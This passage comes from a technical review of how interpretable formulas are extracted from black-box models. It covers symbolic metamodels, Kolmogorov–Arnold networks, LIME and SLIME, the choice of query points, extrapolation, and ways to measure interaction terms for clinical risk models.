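The main experiment used two kinds of black box, a neural network and a support vector machine, on five public datasets, including wine quality and concrete strength. Five random splits for each combination of model and dataset gave 50 surrogates. The average R² between surrogate and black box was above 0.95 in nine of the ten combinations and 0.904 in the other. Of the 50 surrogates, 48 had three terms or fewer, and 15 had only one.

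The formulas are longer than those figures suggest, because every term contains a weight for every input. A two-term formula for the wine data has 22 weights, plus the parameters of its G-functions. Some of the models were also poor, which may have made them easier to copy. The network for wine quality had an R² of only 0.18 against the real ratings, and so did its surrogate. The support vector machine for concrete strength had an R² of 0.68. Its surrogates needed up to five terms and reached 0.62.

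The design of another test favoured Symbolic Pursuit. The black box was a linear function of three inputs, and each method had to recover its coefficients. The squared error was 0.02 for Symbolic Pursuit and 0.66 for both LIME and SHAP. But SHAP estimates how far each input moves a prediction from the average. For a linear function, that is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, so SHAP would not return the coefficients even if it worked perfectly.

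Crabbe and colleagues examined a two-term surrogate for the wine network and found that neither G-function matched a familiar function. They therefore had to approximate the formula around a single wine, first with a linear function and then with a quadratic. The linear approximation and LIME both placed alcohol, sulphates and pH among the most important inputs for that wine, but only LIME included sulphur dioxide. The quadratic suggested interactions between acidity and other inputs. These approximations are useful, but they describe the model only near one case, and a global formula was supposed to improve on such local explanations. Crabbe and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas "frequently involve unfamiliar functions". They also warn that a smooth surrogate may not suit tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps. The breast cancer model that Alaa and van der Schaar set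 out to explain was tree-based.

### Replacing G-functions with familiar ones

The 2023 method in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* gives up the large continuous family and keeps a short list of functions that people recognise:

- a cubic polynomial
- an exponential, ae^(−bx)
- a sine, a·sin(bx + c)
- a logarithm, a·log(bx + c)
- a simple fraction, ax/(bx² + cx + d)

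It arranges them in a three-layer tree, with the inputs at the bottom, a few nodes in the middle and the output at the top. Each connection applies one function from the list, and each node adds up what it receives. The structure follows Kolmogorov's theorem but has fewer middle nodes.

Genetic programming searches over the trees, and gradient descent tunes each tree for a fixed number of steps before the program compares it with the black box. Crossover copies a middle node and its connections from one tree into another. Mutation changes a connection's function or deletes the connection. An optional penalty on the number of connections favours shorter formulas.

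The method's developers tested it on four known functions of two inputs. These are the R² values:

| Function | Primitive functions | Metamodel of 2019 | Symbolic Pursuit | gplearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−3x₁ + x₂) | 0.996 | 0.273 | 0.958 | 0.658 |
| sin(x₁x₂) | 0.962 | −2.04 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| x₁x₂/(x₁² + x₂) | 0.895 | −5.46 | 0.878 | 0.256 |
| sinc(x₁² + x₂) | 0.952 | −0.263 | 0.937 | 0.886 |

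The 2019 method did far worse here than in its own tests with one input, partly because its additive design cannot express exp(−3x₁ + x₂). But the design does provide functions of products, such as sin(x₁x₂), so its failure on that formula must come from the fixed settings or from gradient descent stopping at a poor solution.

For exp(−3x₁ + x₂), the 2023 method returned this formula:

0.854 exp( −2.438 sin(1.371x₁ − 0.0318) + 0.684x₂/(0.016x₂² + 0.204x₂ + 0.426) )

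The paper counts this as identifying the functional form. The outer exponential is correct, but a sine and a fraction replace two straight lines. The difference is small when x₁ and x₂ are between 0 and 1, but at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0 the formula gives 0.31 and the true function gives 0.0025. Familiar functions make a formula easier to read, but they can suggest a sine wave where the model has none.

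On models trained to predict the drag of yachts, the method was about as faithful as Symbolic Pursuit. When the model was a neural network, the method's formula had an R² of 0.993 against it, and Symbolic Pursuit's had 0.978. For a support vector machine, the values were 0.967 and 0.974. On the neural network, the method took 45 minutes and Symbolic Pursuit took 215, because Symbolic Pursuit has to evaluate G-functions, which take one to four seconds each.

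The same paper wrongly criticises Symbolic Pursuit for being unable to represent even x₁x₂. Symbolic Pursuit can use squares of weighted sums, and x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². The second square takes two terms, because Symbolic Pursuit sets negative projections to zero. The criticism is fair as a point about readability, though, since a reader could easily miss that three squared sums amount to a simple product.

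### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In 2024, Ziming Liu, Max Tegmark and colleagues approached the same theorem differently. They let a network learn arbitrary curves and then looked for formulas, rather than choosing a family of formulas at the start. They called this a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, after Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold.

An ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In a KAN, every connection has a curve of its own, and the nodes only add:

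yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

Each curve φ is mainly a spline, a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. Gradient descent adjusts the spline coefficients, so it can bend a curve into nearly any shape. With two layers, the network has the inner and outer functions of Kolmogorov's theorem. Users can add more layers, and a later version also has nodes that multiply.

Getting a formula takes three further steps. The user first prunes connections that contribute little. A program then compares each remaining curve with a library of functions, stretching and shifting each candidate g to fit:

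φ(x) ≈ α · g(βx + γ) + δ

Finally, the program replaces the curve with the best candidate and combines all the replacements into one expression.

This procedure needs access to the network's internals, so query access is not enough. Researchers usually train a KAN on the original data, so the formula describes the KAN itself. To explain a different black-box model, an analyst would have to train the KAN on that model's predictions.

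In *Interpretable machine learning for thermoelectric materials design with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, Fronzi, Ford and colleagues (2026) used this method to predict the electrical properties of crystals. Their network had 128 inputs and 16 middle nodes, giving 2,064 curves before pruning. They removed connections with coefficients below 0.01 and replaced a curve with a library function if the function matched it with an R² of at least 0.9. A replacement can therefore miss up to a tenth of a curve's variation, and these errors can build up when one curve feeds into another.

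The inputs also limit what a reader can learn from the formula. They are embeddings, numbers that another neural network computed from each crystal's structure, so a single input has no obvious physical meaning.

### Choosing a function for each curve

The standard procedure replaces each curve separately. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, give two reasons why this is fragile. Several library functions may fit a short stretch of curve almost equally well, so a small change in training can change which one is chosen. A replacement that fits its own curve well can also disrupt the rest of the network, because it passes slightly different values to later curves.

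They instead try each candidate inside the network. The program replaces the most important remaining curve with a library function, briefly retrains the whole network and records the error. It then restores the network and tries the next function. Once it has tried them all, it keeps the one with the lowest error and moves on to the next curve.

The tests used ten physics equations from the Feynman collection and a library of 25 functions, and varied the network's width, the pruning and other settings. Some networks used a different type of curve instead of splines. In-context selection had the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations, between 63% and 99.8% lower than that of the standard procedure. On the other three, the standard procedure with the different type of curve performed best.

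In-context selection gave the largest improvement on the equation for friction, which is the product of two inputs. The standard procedure had a median squared error of 9.49 on it, compared with 0.021 for in-context selection. On a kinetic energy equation, the standard procedure's error averaged 1,310 across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, while the average with in-context selection was 0.74. A single run of the standard procedure could therefore have produced either a reasonable formula or a useless one.

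In-context selection requires a lot of computation, with 25 trials of 100 training steps for every curve, and the comparison did not give the methods equal computing time. Sovrano and colleagues measured prediction error but did not score whether the formulas were correct. They note that different functions can be impossible to tell apart over a limited range. The retraining uses the original data, so the final formula reflects that data as well as the network the user started with.

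### Curves that match no familiar function

Careful selection cannot help if the curves do not resemble any function in the library, which can happen even when a network's predictions are exactly right. In the running example, one KAN could compute the interaction with two logarithms and an exponential, as above, while another could use the squares of a + b and a − b. A third could combine oddly shaped curves whose peculiarities cancel out. All three would make identical predictions, so their training error would be the same.

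In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2025) found a case like this with sin(x)/x. A standard KAN with a multiplying node predicted the function accurately, but none of its active curves matched a short formula.

They measure the problem with "symbolic fidelity", the share of a network's active curves that a short sum of library functions can match within a set tolerance. Unlike faithfulness, symbolic fidelity concerns only whether the curves look like formulas.

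S2KAN uses the function library during training. Each curve is a sum of library functions and a spline, and each part has a gate that can close to remove it. The training objective adds a penalty for every open gate. The penalty is one unit for an ordinary library function and about fifteen for a spline, so the network keeps a spline only where it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The gates open and close gradually, so gradient descent can adjust them along with the network's other parameters.

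The table shows median results on four real datasets. A curve counts as matched here if a single library function reproduces it with an R² of at least 0.99.

| Dataset | Test R², KAN | Test R², S2KAN | Curves matched, KAN | Curves matched, S2KAN | Parameters, KAN | Parameters, S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerofoil noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 14% | 33% | 450 | 104 |
| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 26% | 82% | 6,720 | 76 |
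| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 13% | 50% | 375 | 37 |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 3% | 25% | 450 | 61 |

In the standard KANs, a single library function could replace at most about a quarter of the curves without a noticeable change. Sums of up to three functions raised the figure to between 34% and 83%, but made the formula longer. The comparison somewhat favours S2KAN, since the library used for scoring can overlap with the one it trained on. The formulas are also still long. The typical concrete network kept 61 active curves, and Bagrow and Bongard say that even a network of only simple curves can produce a cumbersome expression.

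Simpler curves made some predictions more sensible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the standard KAN predicted that strength would fall by more than 1 megapascal at some point for 63.5% of recipes. S2KAN predicted such a drop for only 8.8%, although its test error was slightly larger. The two methods also differ in their training objectives, so the library may not fully explain the difference.

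S2KAN was less accurate than the standard KAN on some artificial problems. For sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, the standard KAN fitted almost perfectly with every architecture, but S2KAN's median R² fell to 0.95 with three middle nodes and to 0.80 when the network also had a multiplying node.

### How often the right formula comes out

*Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) tested KANs on six systems with known, simple rules, such as z² + c and cos(z) + c. The curve fits indicated the right kind of function in all six, with R² ranging from 0.905 for z·e^z to 0.989 for the exponential and the cosine. Finding the right kind of function is easier than finding the whole equation, and when R² is near 0.9, other functions could fit as well.

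Physicists have also used a KAN to look for the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, which relates the masses of certain particles to two quantum numbers, isospin and hypercharge. According to *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), the KAN recovered a compact formula of the right kind with a typical error of 1.10 MeV, compared with 3.18 MeV for PySR's formula. When the researchers gave PySR extra inputs such as the square of the isospin, its reported error fell to 0.75 MeV, lower than the KAN's, but the formula did not resemble the known law. The main test used eight particles that have only four different combinations of the two quantum numbers so, as with Kepler's six planets, the fit alone is not enough to tell which formula is right. The researchers could recognise the correct one only because they already knew it.

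*KAN-SR* (2025), which uses a KAN to guide a symbolic regression search, has the broadest test. It reports how often each method recovered the true formula on a version of the Feynman problems, with and without irrelevant inputs added.

| Problems | KAN-SR | PySR | KAN-SR, irrelevant inputs added | PySR, irrelevant inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 60% | 86.7% | 20% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 55% | 5% |
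| Hard | 12% | 4% | 10% | 0% |

The PySR figures come from an earlier benchmark, not new runs, so differences in software versions and computing time could explain some of the gap. The columns with irrelevant inputs matter more for medicine, where a dataset may contain dozens of measurements unrelated to the outcome. KAN-SR lost few of its successes when such inputs were present, while PySR lost most of them. Even so, KAN-SR missed the true formula on nine out of ten hard problems, although all of them had an exact formula to find.

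## Choosing where to query the model

An analyst fits a surrogate at a finite set of inputs, and a different set can give a different formula even with the same model and search method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in neural network research, defines any such explanation by three choices: the distribution of queries it should cover, the forms it may take, and the measure of its errors.

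The example model, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, shows how much the queries matter. Suppose the analyst allows only linear formulas, which cannot include the product. The closest one depends on where the queries lie:

| Query points | Closest linear formula | Log-odds at a = 1, b = 0 (model: −1) | Log-odds at a = 1, b = 1 (model: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the square | −3.375 + 2.75a + 1.75b | −0.63 | 1.13 |
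| Patients whose a and b are always equal | −3.25 + 4.5a, among others | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Close to a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | −3.06 + 2.3a + 1.3b | −0.76 | 0.54 |
| Close to a = 0.8, b = 0.8 | −3.96 + 3.2a + 2.2b | −0.76 | 1.44 |

Each formula is the best linear match to the model at its own query points.

### Sampling the whole range or sampling patients

Alaa and van der Schaar's definition of the task weights every combination of inputs equally. To follow it, the analyst draws each input uniformly from its range, independently of the others. The resulting formula is faithful to the model on average across all possible combinations.

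Querying a model at synthetic points requires no patient data, so an auditor can do it without seeing the training set. Jiménez and Pujol (2026) work under that restriction in *Smoothing the Black-Box*. They copy classifiers by querying them at up to a million synthetic points and training new models on the outputs. They measure the copies' faithfulness on a separate uniform sample and their accuracy on real test cases. One of their datasets, on breast cancer, has 30 inputs, so even a grid with two values per input would have more than a billion points.

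Many uniformly sampled points also describe patients who could not exist. If a model takes height, weight and body mass index, the first two determine the third, so independent draws almost never describe a possible person. Other combinations are possible but very rare. If ordinary patients fall within the middle 80% of the range on each of ten inputs, only about 11% of uniform points fall within those limits on all ten. The model still returns predictions for the rest, though it had little or no training data there. Fitting those predictions uses some of a short formula's limited flexibility. The same problem can arise when language models are queried with simulated patients.

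Sampling from real records makes the formula faithful to the model on patients like those in the records. Common kinds of patient count most in the fit, so a formula can have errors seven times larger for the 1% of patients over 90 than for everyone else, and its average squared error will rise by only about half. The analyst needs only the patients' inputs, because the model supplies the targets, and so can use records without known outcomes, including those from a hospital that plans to use the formula.

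### When two inputs move together

Real records cause a different problem when two measurements rise and fall together. In the extreme case, a and b are equal in every record, so 1.5ab and 1.5a² fit the example model equally well on those records. At a = 1 and b = 0, however, ab is 0 and a² is 1, so the two formulas differ by 1.5 in log-odds. The formula with ab gives a risk of 27%, which matches the model, while the one with a² gives 62%.

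A preference for short formulas can make this worse. When a and b are equal, the model's formula reduces to a(1.5a + 3) − 3, which has nine nodes instead of eleven and leaves out blood pressure. It fits every record perfectly but gives a risk of 82% at a = 1 and b = 0. Another nine-node formula, a(1.5b + 3) − 3, fits just as well and gives 50% at the same point. The records can't be used to tell which is right, so the formula the program returns depends on chance or on its settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability and warns that explanations that fit equally well can differ arbitrarily on unseen data.

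Clinical measurements seldom track each other exactly, but many come close, such as weight and waist size or systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Suppose b equals a plus a random deviation with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a correlation of about 0.94. Replacing 1.5ab with 1.5a² then typically changes the log-odds by only about 0.09. A search could still detect the difference in a model's exact outputs, but an analyst who accepts small errors for a shorter formula might choose one that omits the interaction. A formula without blood pressure justifies concluding that the model ignores blood pressure only if the queries varied it separately from age.

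With query access, the analyst can submit a = 1 and b = 0 and see that the model returns −1, which rules out the square. Someone fitting a formula to outcomes would have to find patients with those values. But if the model's training data contained no such patients, its output there shows how it fills a gap in the data and is weak evidence about disease.

Queries should therefore include rare patients but can leave out impossible ones. An old person with low blood pressure may turn up in any clinic, so the analyst should query the model about such people even if the records contain none. The analyst can leave out impossible combinations, such as a diastolic pressure above the systolic. A reasonable design starts from real records, adds medically possible queries that break up the correlations in those records, and reports the formula's error separately for the real records and the added queries.

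### LIME and the meaning of "near"

An analyst who wants to explain one prediction can query the model around that case alone. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It generates variations of the case x, queries the model f at each one, and chooses the simple model g that minimises

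Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the variations z. D is the distance from the case, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. Ω penalizes complexity. g is usually a linear formula with a limited number of inputs, and its coefficients are the explanation.

Such a method aims for results like those in the last two rows of the table above, where the age coefficient is 2.3 near one patient and 3.2 near the other. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a formula can be faithful near one case but not overall, and that no linear formula will be faithful if the model curves sharply even close to the case.

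For tabular data, LIME also samples more widely than the "local" in its name suggests. According to *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018), it draws its points from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, whichever case it is explaining, so only the weights make the fit local. The default kernel width is 0.75√n for n inputs, or about 2.4 standard deviations for ten inputs. By the formula above, a point at a typical distance from an average patient still gets about a sixth of the full weight.

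Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested how much the choice of query points matters. They used LIME and LEMON to explain three kinds of classifier on five datasets, including diabetes, breast cancer and liver disease, at six kernel widths. Both methods fit a linear formula, but LEMON draws its points directly from the neighbourhood of the case. LEMON's error was 47% lower on average, so nearly half of LIME's error came from where it queried the model.

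Shrestha and colleagues' own method, HF-LIME, keeps the local sampling but replaces the straight line with a chain of straight pieces that can bend and include interactions. This brought the reduction to 65%. For a random forest on the diabetes data at the narrowest width, the typical error in predicted probability was 0.072 for LIME, 0.036 for LEMON and 0.009 for HF-LIME. Their results include exceptions to their claim that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every setting. For the breast cancer network at LIME's default width, the error was 0.228 for LEMON, 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME, which is close to the largest possible error for a probability.

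### Symbolic formulas around one case

Symbolic regression can also supply the local formula. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023) describes an early version, GPX, which samples points around a case and evolves an expression tree to match the model's outputs at those points. Its developers reported that it captured the model's behaviour better than LIME or a decision tree.

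In 2025 Kei Sen Fong and Mehul Motani introduced SLIME, which adds real data to the synthetic points. The S stands for "supralocal". It takes the J real cases nearest to the case of interest x, draws further points from a normal distribution centred on x, and queries the model at all of them. It then searches for the formula s that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − s(z))² over the synthetic points + M · Σ (f(z) − s(z))² over the real neighbours

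In the first sum, π is a distance weight like the one in LIME, so synthetic points count less the further they are from x. The second sum has no distance weight and counts every real neighbour M times, so a larger M ties the formula more closely to combinations of inputs that occur in practice. J also controls the size of the region, because the spread of the synthetic points depends on the spread of the neighbours.

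The default settings need care. SymTorch's tutorial, *SupraLocal Interpretable Model Agnostic Explanations (SLIME)*, lists them as ten neighbours, M = 1 and no synthetic points. With these settings the first sum disappears, and the search fits a formula to only ten cases, which many wrong formulas could match. The tutorial uses 50 neighbours and 10,000 synthetic points to explain a network that separates two spirals. Even then, a constant was almost right, because the network assigned nearly all the weighted points to one class. A simple threshold on one input removed almost all the remaining error, but PySR chose a twelve-node rule containing a cosine because that rule's loss was exactly zero, which made its score infinite.

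Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, the paper behind this software, compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a neural network on each, picked five cases at random and fitted both surrogates around every case. They then tested the surrogates on 500 new points from the same neighbourhood. Averaged over the cases, the published results come to this:

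| Measure | Cases | LIME | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean divergence from the model's class probabilities at the case itself (0 is a perfect match) | 30 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Mean error nearby, California house prices | 5 | 3.66 | 0.45 |
| Mean error nearby, concrete strength | 5 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| Median weighted R² nearby, both regression datasets | 10 | −26.5 | 0.21 |

The errors in the middle rows are in standard deviations of the target. SLIME had the higher R² in all ten regression cases, but its R² was negative in four of them, where a constant would have fitted better.

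LIME's use of straight lines can't fully explain its poor figures. A flat line through the mean has an R² of zero, so a line fitted to the right neighbourhood should do about that well or better. But Tan and colleagues ran the LIME library with its default settings, which sample far more widely than the neighbourhood they used for testing. The benchmark therefore measures the combined benefit of using a flexible formula and querying in the right place. Fitting a linear formula to SLIME's points would separate the two.

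A surrogate can also match the model well at the case being explained but poorly at nearby points. For one person in the Adult census data, SLIME's divergence at the case itself was 0.04 and LIME's was 0.38. Over the surrounding points, however, SLIME's cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident errors, was 15.9, compared with 1.2 for LIME.

All these numbers measure how faithful a formula is to the model near a case. Nobody used the formulas, so the benchmark cannot show whether they help anyone. Many would be hard to use. Those for the census data, for example, contain seven to ten inputs each. One of the shortest predicts a house price as −0.36 times the average number of rooms plus 1.43 times income divided by household size, but its R² is −0.17. Ribeiro and colleagues did test LIME on people, and found that non-experts could use its explanations to pick the classifier that would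 generalise better.

Flexible surrogates do not always fit better, and they can also be less stable. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's linear formula with a decision tree whose splits are gradual. The local R² rose from 0.30 to 0.96 on California house prices but fell from 0.87 to 0.71 on another housing dataset. They also repeated each explanation with new random points and measured how similar the results were. On images of handwritten digits, the similarity fell from 0.98 for the linear formula to 0.82 for the tree. They consider such variation acceptable, but a clinician who got a different explanation for the same patient on a second run might disagree. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates*, presented at ICML in 2026, adds less flexibility, letting each input's line bend at the patient's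 own value, and reports better faithfulness and stability than LIME.

### One formula or many

Tan and colleagues recommend local formulas for models too complex for a single equation. However, each patient then needs a separate formula, and a collection of these formulas cannot serve as a published risk equation.

Local formulas can still reveal how a model behaves if the analyst chooses the cases well. In the example, the age coefficient rises from 2.3 at a = b = 0.2 to 3.2 at a = b = 0.8, but both inputs changed, so either could have caused the rise. In a third case, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the coefficient is 2.3 again, which shows that the effect of age depends on blood pressure.

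A global formula doesn't have to be pieced together in this way, but it can be very wrong for particular patients even when its average error is small. For instance, the linear formula fitted to evenly sampled points fits well on average but overstates the risk of an old patient with low blood pressure.

### Outside the sampled region

A formula returns a number even for inputs far from every query. Two formulas that agree inside the sampled region can diverge quickly outside it. The nine-node product (a + 1.25)(b + 2.25) − 5.94 stays close to the example model everywhere on the square, but outside it, at a = b = −1, the product is off by 1.13 in log-odds and gives a risk of 0.36% instead of 1.1%.

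Extrapolation works best when the search finds the true law. Ferguson and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the first half of a thrown ball's flight and had them predict the second half. A linear model, a random forest and a neural network did badly. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves, did well only with suitable settings. PySR did well, and its Pareto front contained the formula that generated the data. However, a thrown ball follows a parabola, which a search can find easily. In an example from *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for equation discovery, PySR's formula also predicts better than a black-box model outside the training range.

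A formula can sometimes extrapolate well just by having the right behaviour at large values. Morales and Sheppard tested formulas on a range twice as wide as the one used for fitting. On one problem, their method returned roughly 2 − 1/(1 + x₀⁴) − 1/(1 + x₁⁴), while PySR returned tanh(cosh(x₀) − 1.04) + tanh(cosh(x₁) − 1.04). The two formulas have different forms, but both level off at 2, so they stay close however large the inputs are.

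Polynomials often fail outside the training range because they keep growing. *Data-derived extrapolation priors for post-hoc Pareto reranking in symbolic regression* (2026) describes runs in which PySR's selection rule picked a polynomial that fitted the training range but diverged soon beyond it. The same Pareto front contained a much better formula, with a training loss less than twice as high. The paper's remedy is to check how steeply each formula changes at the edge of the data. In 19 of 100 runs on standard test equations, no formula on the front passed this check, so choosing more carefully could not have helped.

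Extra queries do not always help either. *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?* (2025) added points labelled by a trained model to the search data, which improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) therefore reports errors inside and outside the training range separately, which makes such failures visible.

A distilled formula that extrapolates well may no longer match the model it came from. A boosted tree ensemble gives constant predictions beyond its last split, so a formula that continues a rising trend past that point no longer describes the ensemble, even if the trend is real. In one of Tan and colleagues' physics experiments, formulas distilled from a network predicted new trajectories better than the network did, so they cannot have reproduced its errors there.

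Clinical data rarely come with a known law to recover. A risk equation fitted to queries about people aged 40 to 80 will still produce a risk for someone aged 95. Its developers should publish the range they queried for each input and any combinations of inputs they left out, so that a calculator can reject patients the queries didn't cover.

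## Extracting interaction terms

A regression with ten predictors can include 45 pairwise products, and one with 100 predictors can include 4,950. Analysts usually leave them all out or add a few chosen from clinical experience. Tree ensembles and neural networks fit interactions without anyone specifying them. An analyst can therefore use a trained model to find the missing products, add them to the regression, and fit it to patients' outcomes as usual.

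### The double difference

The simplest measure of an interaction needs four predictions. For two inputs that each go from 0 to 1 while all others stay fixed, it is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The double difference is the effect of raising the first input when the second is high, minus the same effect when the second is low. In the example model, −3 + 2a + b + 1.5ab, it equals 1.5 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 1.5, the coefficient of ab. If a model only adds a function of a to a function of b, the double difference is zero whichever values the analyst compares. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) gives the version for larger groups, which adds or subtracts the prediction for every combination of high and low inputs, so three inputs require eight predictions and ten require 1,024.

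The double difference also puts a number on the scale dependence noted earlier. For the example model without the term 1.5ab, it is zero in log-odds but not in risk:

| Scale | Both low | Only age high | Only blood pressure high | Both high | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.16 |

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler case. Taking the logarithm of the product xy removes the interaction between x and y, because log(xy) = log x + log y.

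The analyst should measure interactions on the scale on which the regression adds its effects, which for logistic regression is the log-odds scale. Random forests usually output probabilities, and searching these directly can turn up interaction terms that a logistic regression does not need. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first avoids this. A forest sometimes predicts exactly 0 or 1, and these values need a small adjustment before conversion because their log-odds are infinite.

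### Dividing up a model's variance

A double difference describes only four points. The functional ANOVA decomposition covers the whole range of inputs by splitting a model into an average, effects of single inputs, effects of pairs, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

If the inputs are independent, each part is easy to compute. f₀ is the average prediction. To get fᵢ, the analyst fixes input i, averages the predictions over all the other inputs, and subtracts f₀. To get fᵢⱼ, the analyst fixes inputs i and j, averages over the rest, and subtracts f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. In the example model, with a and b independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, f₀ is −1.125 and the other parts are as follows.

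| Part | Formula | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.75(a − ½) | 2.75²/12 = 0.630 | 69.9% |
| Blood pressure | 1.75(b − ½) | 1.75²/12 = 0.255 | 28.3% |
| Interaction | 1.5(a − ½)(b − ½) | 1.5²/144 = 0.016 | 1.7% |

The parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add to the model's total of 0.901. The average and the two single effects sum to −3.375 + 2.75a + 1.75b, the best additive formula from earlier, which is why that formula captured 98% of the variance. The interaction shifts the log-odds by 0.375 at each corner of the square, even though it accounts for only 1.7% of the variance.

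Clinical measurements are rarely independent. Giles Hooker proposed a version for dependent inputs in 2007, which requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with every function of its inputs taken singly. In effect, single inputs get credit for everything they can explain. The consequences can be large, as this identity shows:

ab = ½a² + ½b² − ½(a − b)²

Only the last term involves both inputs. If b stays within about 0.1 of a, that term barely varies, and the interaction's share of the variance falls from 1.7% to less than 0.01%, even though the model is the same. An interaction's share therefore depends on the patient population as well as the model.

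Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, worked out which functions can make up each part of the decomposition when the inputs are continuous and dependent. They build these functions from polynomials divided by the density of the inputs, which reduces the decomposition to a least-squares fit to the model's predictions. The analyst needs only query access and a sample of realistic inputs. In their experiments, single inputs and pairs often accounted for most of the variance in a model's output, which is encouraging for analysts who want to use only pairwise products as interaction terms. However, their proof assumes that every combination of inputs within the range can occur. Clinical data violate this assumption whenever one measurement limits another. For example, diastolic pressure cannot exceed systolic pressure.

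### The H statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turned the same idea into a score for each pair. Their building block is partial dependence. To find F_jk, the analyst sets inputs j and k to chosen values for every patient, leaves each patient's other inputs alone, and averages the predictions. F_j and F_k fix one input each. After shifting all three functions to have a mean of zero, the analyst computes

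H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

where the sums run over the patients. The result is the share of the pair's joint effect that separate effects cannot explain. The example model has only two inputs, so H² is the interaction's share from the table, 0.0156/0.901 = 0.017, and H is about 0.13.

Because the denominator covers only the pair being tested, H can be high for a pair that has little effect on the model's predictions. Suppose the example model had two more inputs that contributed only 0.1(c − ½)(d − ½). Their H would be 1, the maximum, although the term would account for less than 0.01% of the model's variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model when the aim is to find influential interactions. They also define a statistic for whether an input interacts with any other, which narrows the search before pairs are tested.

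H can be computed for any black box because it requires only predictions, but it requires many. Evaluating F_jk for 1,000 patients, averaging over the same 1,000 each time, takes a million predictions per pair of variables.

Inferring interactions from a tree's structure is quicker but unreliable, because a tree can split on age and then on blood pressure even when the two don't interact. For example, if its four leaves have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the double difference is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) adds that a rule with several predictors may reflect only the separate effects of correlated predictors.

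### Derivatives, Shapley values and network weights

For a smooth model, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b serves the same purpose as the double difference. It equals 1.5 everywhere in the example, and it is zero everywhere if two inputs do not interact. The output of a tree ensemble changes in steps, so tree ensembles need finite differences instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Hessians, a method that assigns interactions to a single prediction by accumulating second derivatives along a path from a baseline to one patient.

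Shapley values also explain single predictions, by dividing the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is switched from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the inputs. For a patient with a = b = 1 and a baseline of a = b = 0, the log-odds differ by 4.5. Ordinary Shapley values assign 2.75 to age and 1.75 to blood pressure, which hides the interaction by giving each input half of it. Shapley interaction values, which average double differences, separate the total into 2 for age, 1 for blood pressure and 1.5 for the pair. These values depend on the baseline too, and the same patient's interaction is 0.375 when measured from the average prediction.

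SHAP interaction values are one measure of how two inputs interact, and software can compute them exactly for tree ensembles. But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that the same negative value can arise when two inputs substitute for each other or when one switches the other off.

A neural network's weights offer a quicker way to find candidate interactions, because two inputs can interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit. A method by Michael Tsang and colleagues scores each pair by how strongly both inputs feed into the same units and how strongly those units affect the output. It requires access to the network's weights, so query access is not enough. A high score also needs checking, because a unit that stays within a linear part of its activation function only adds its inputs, which creates no interaction.

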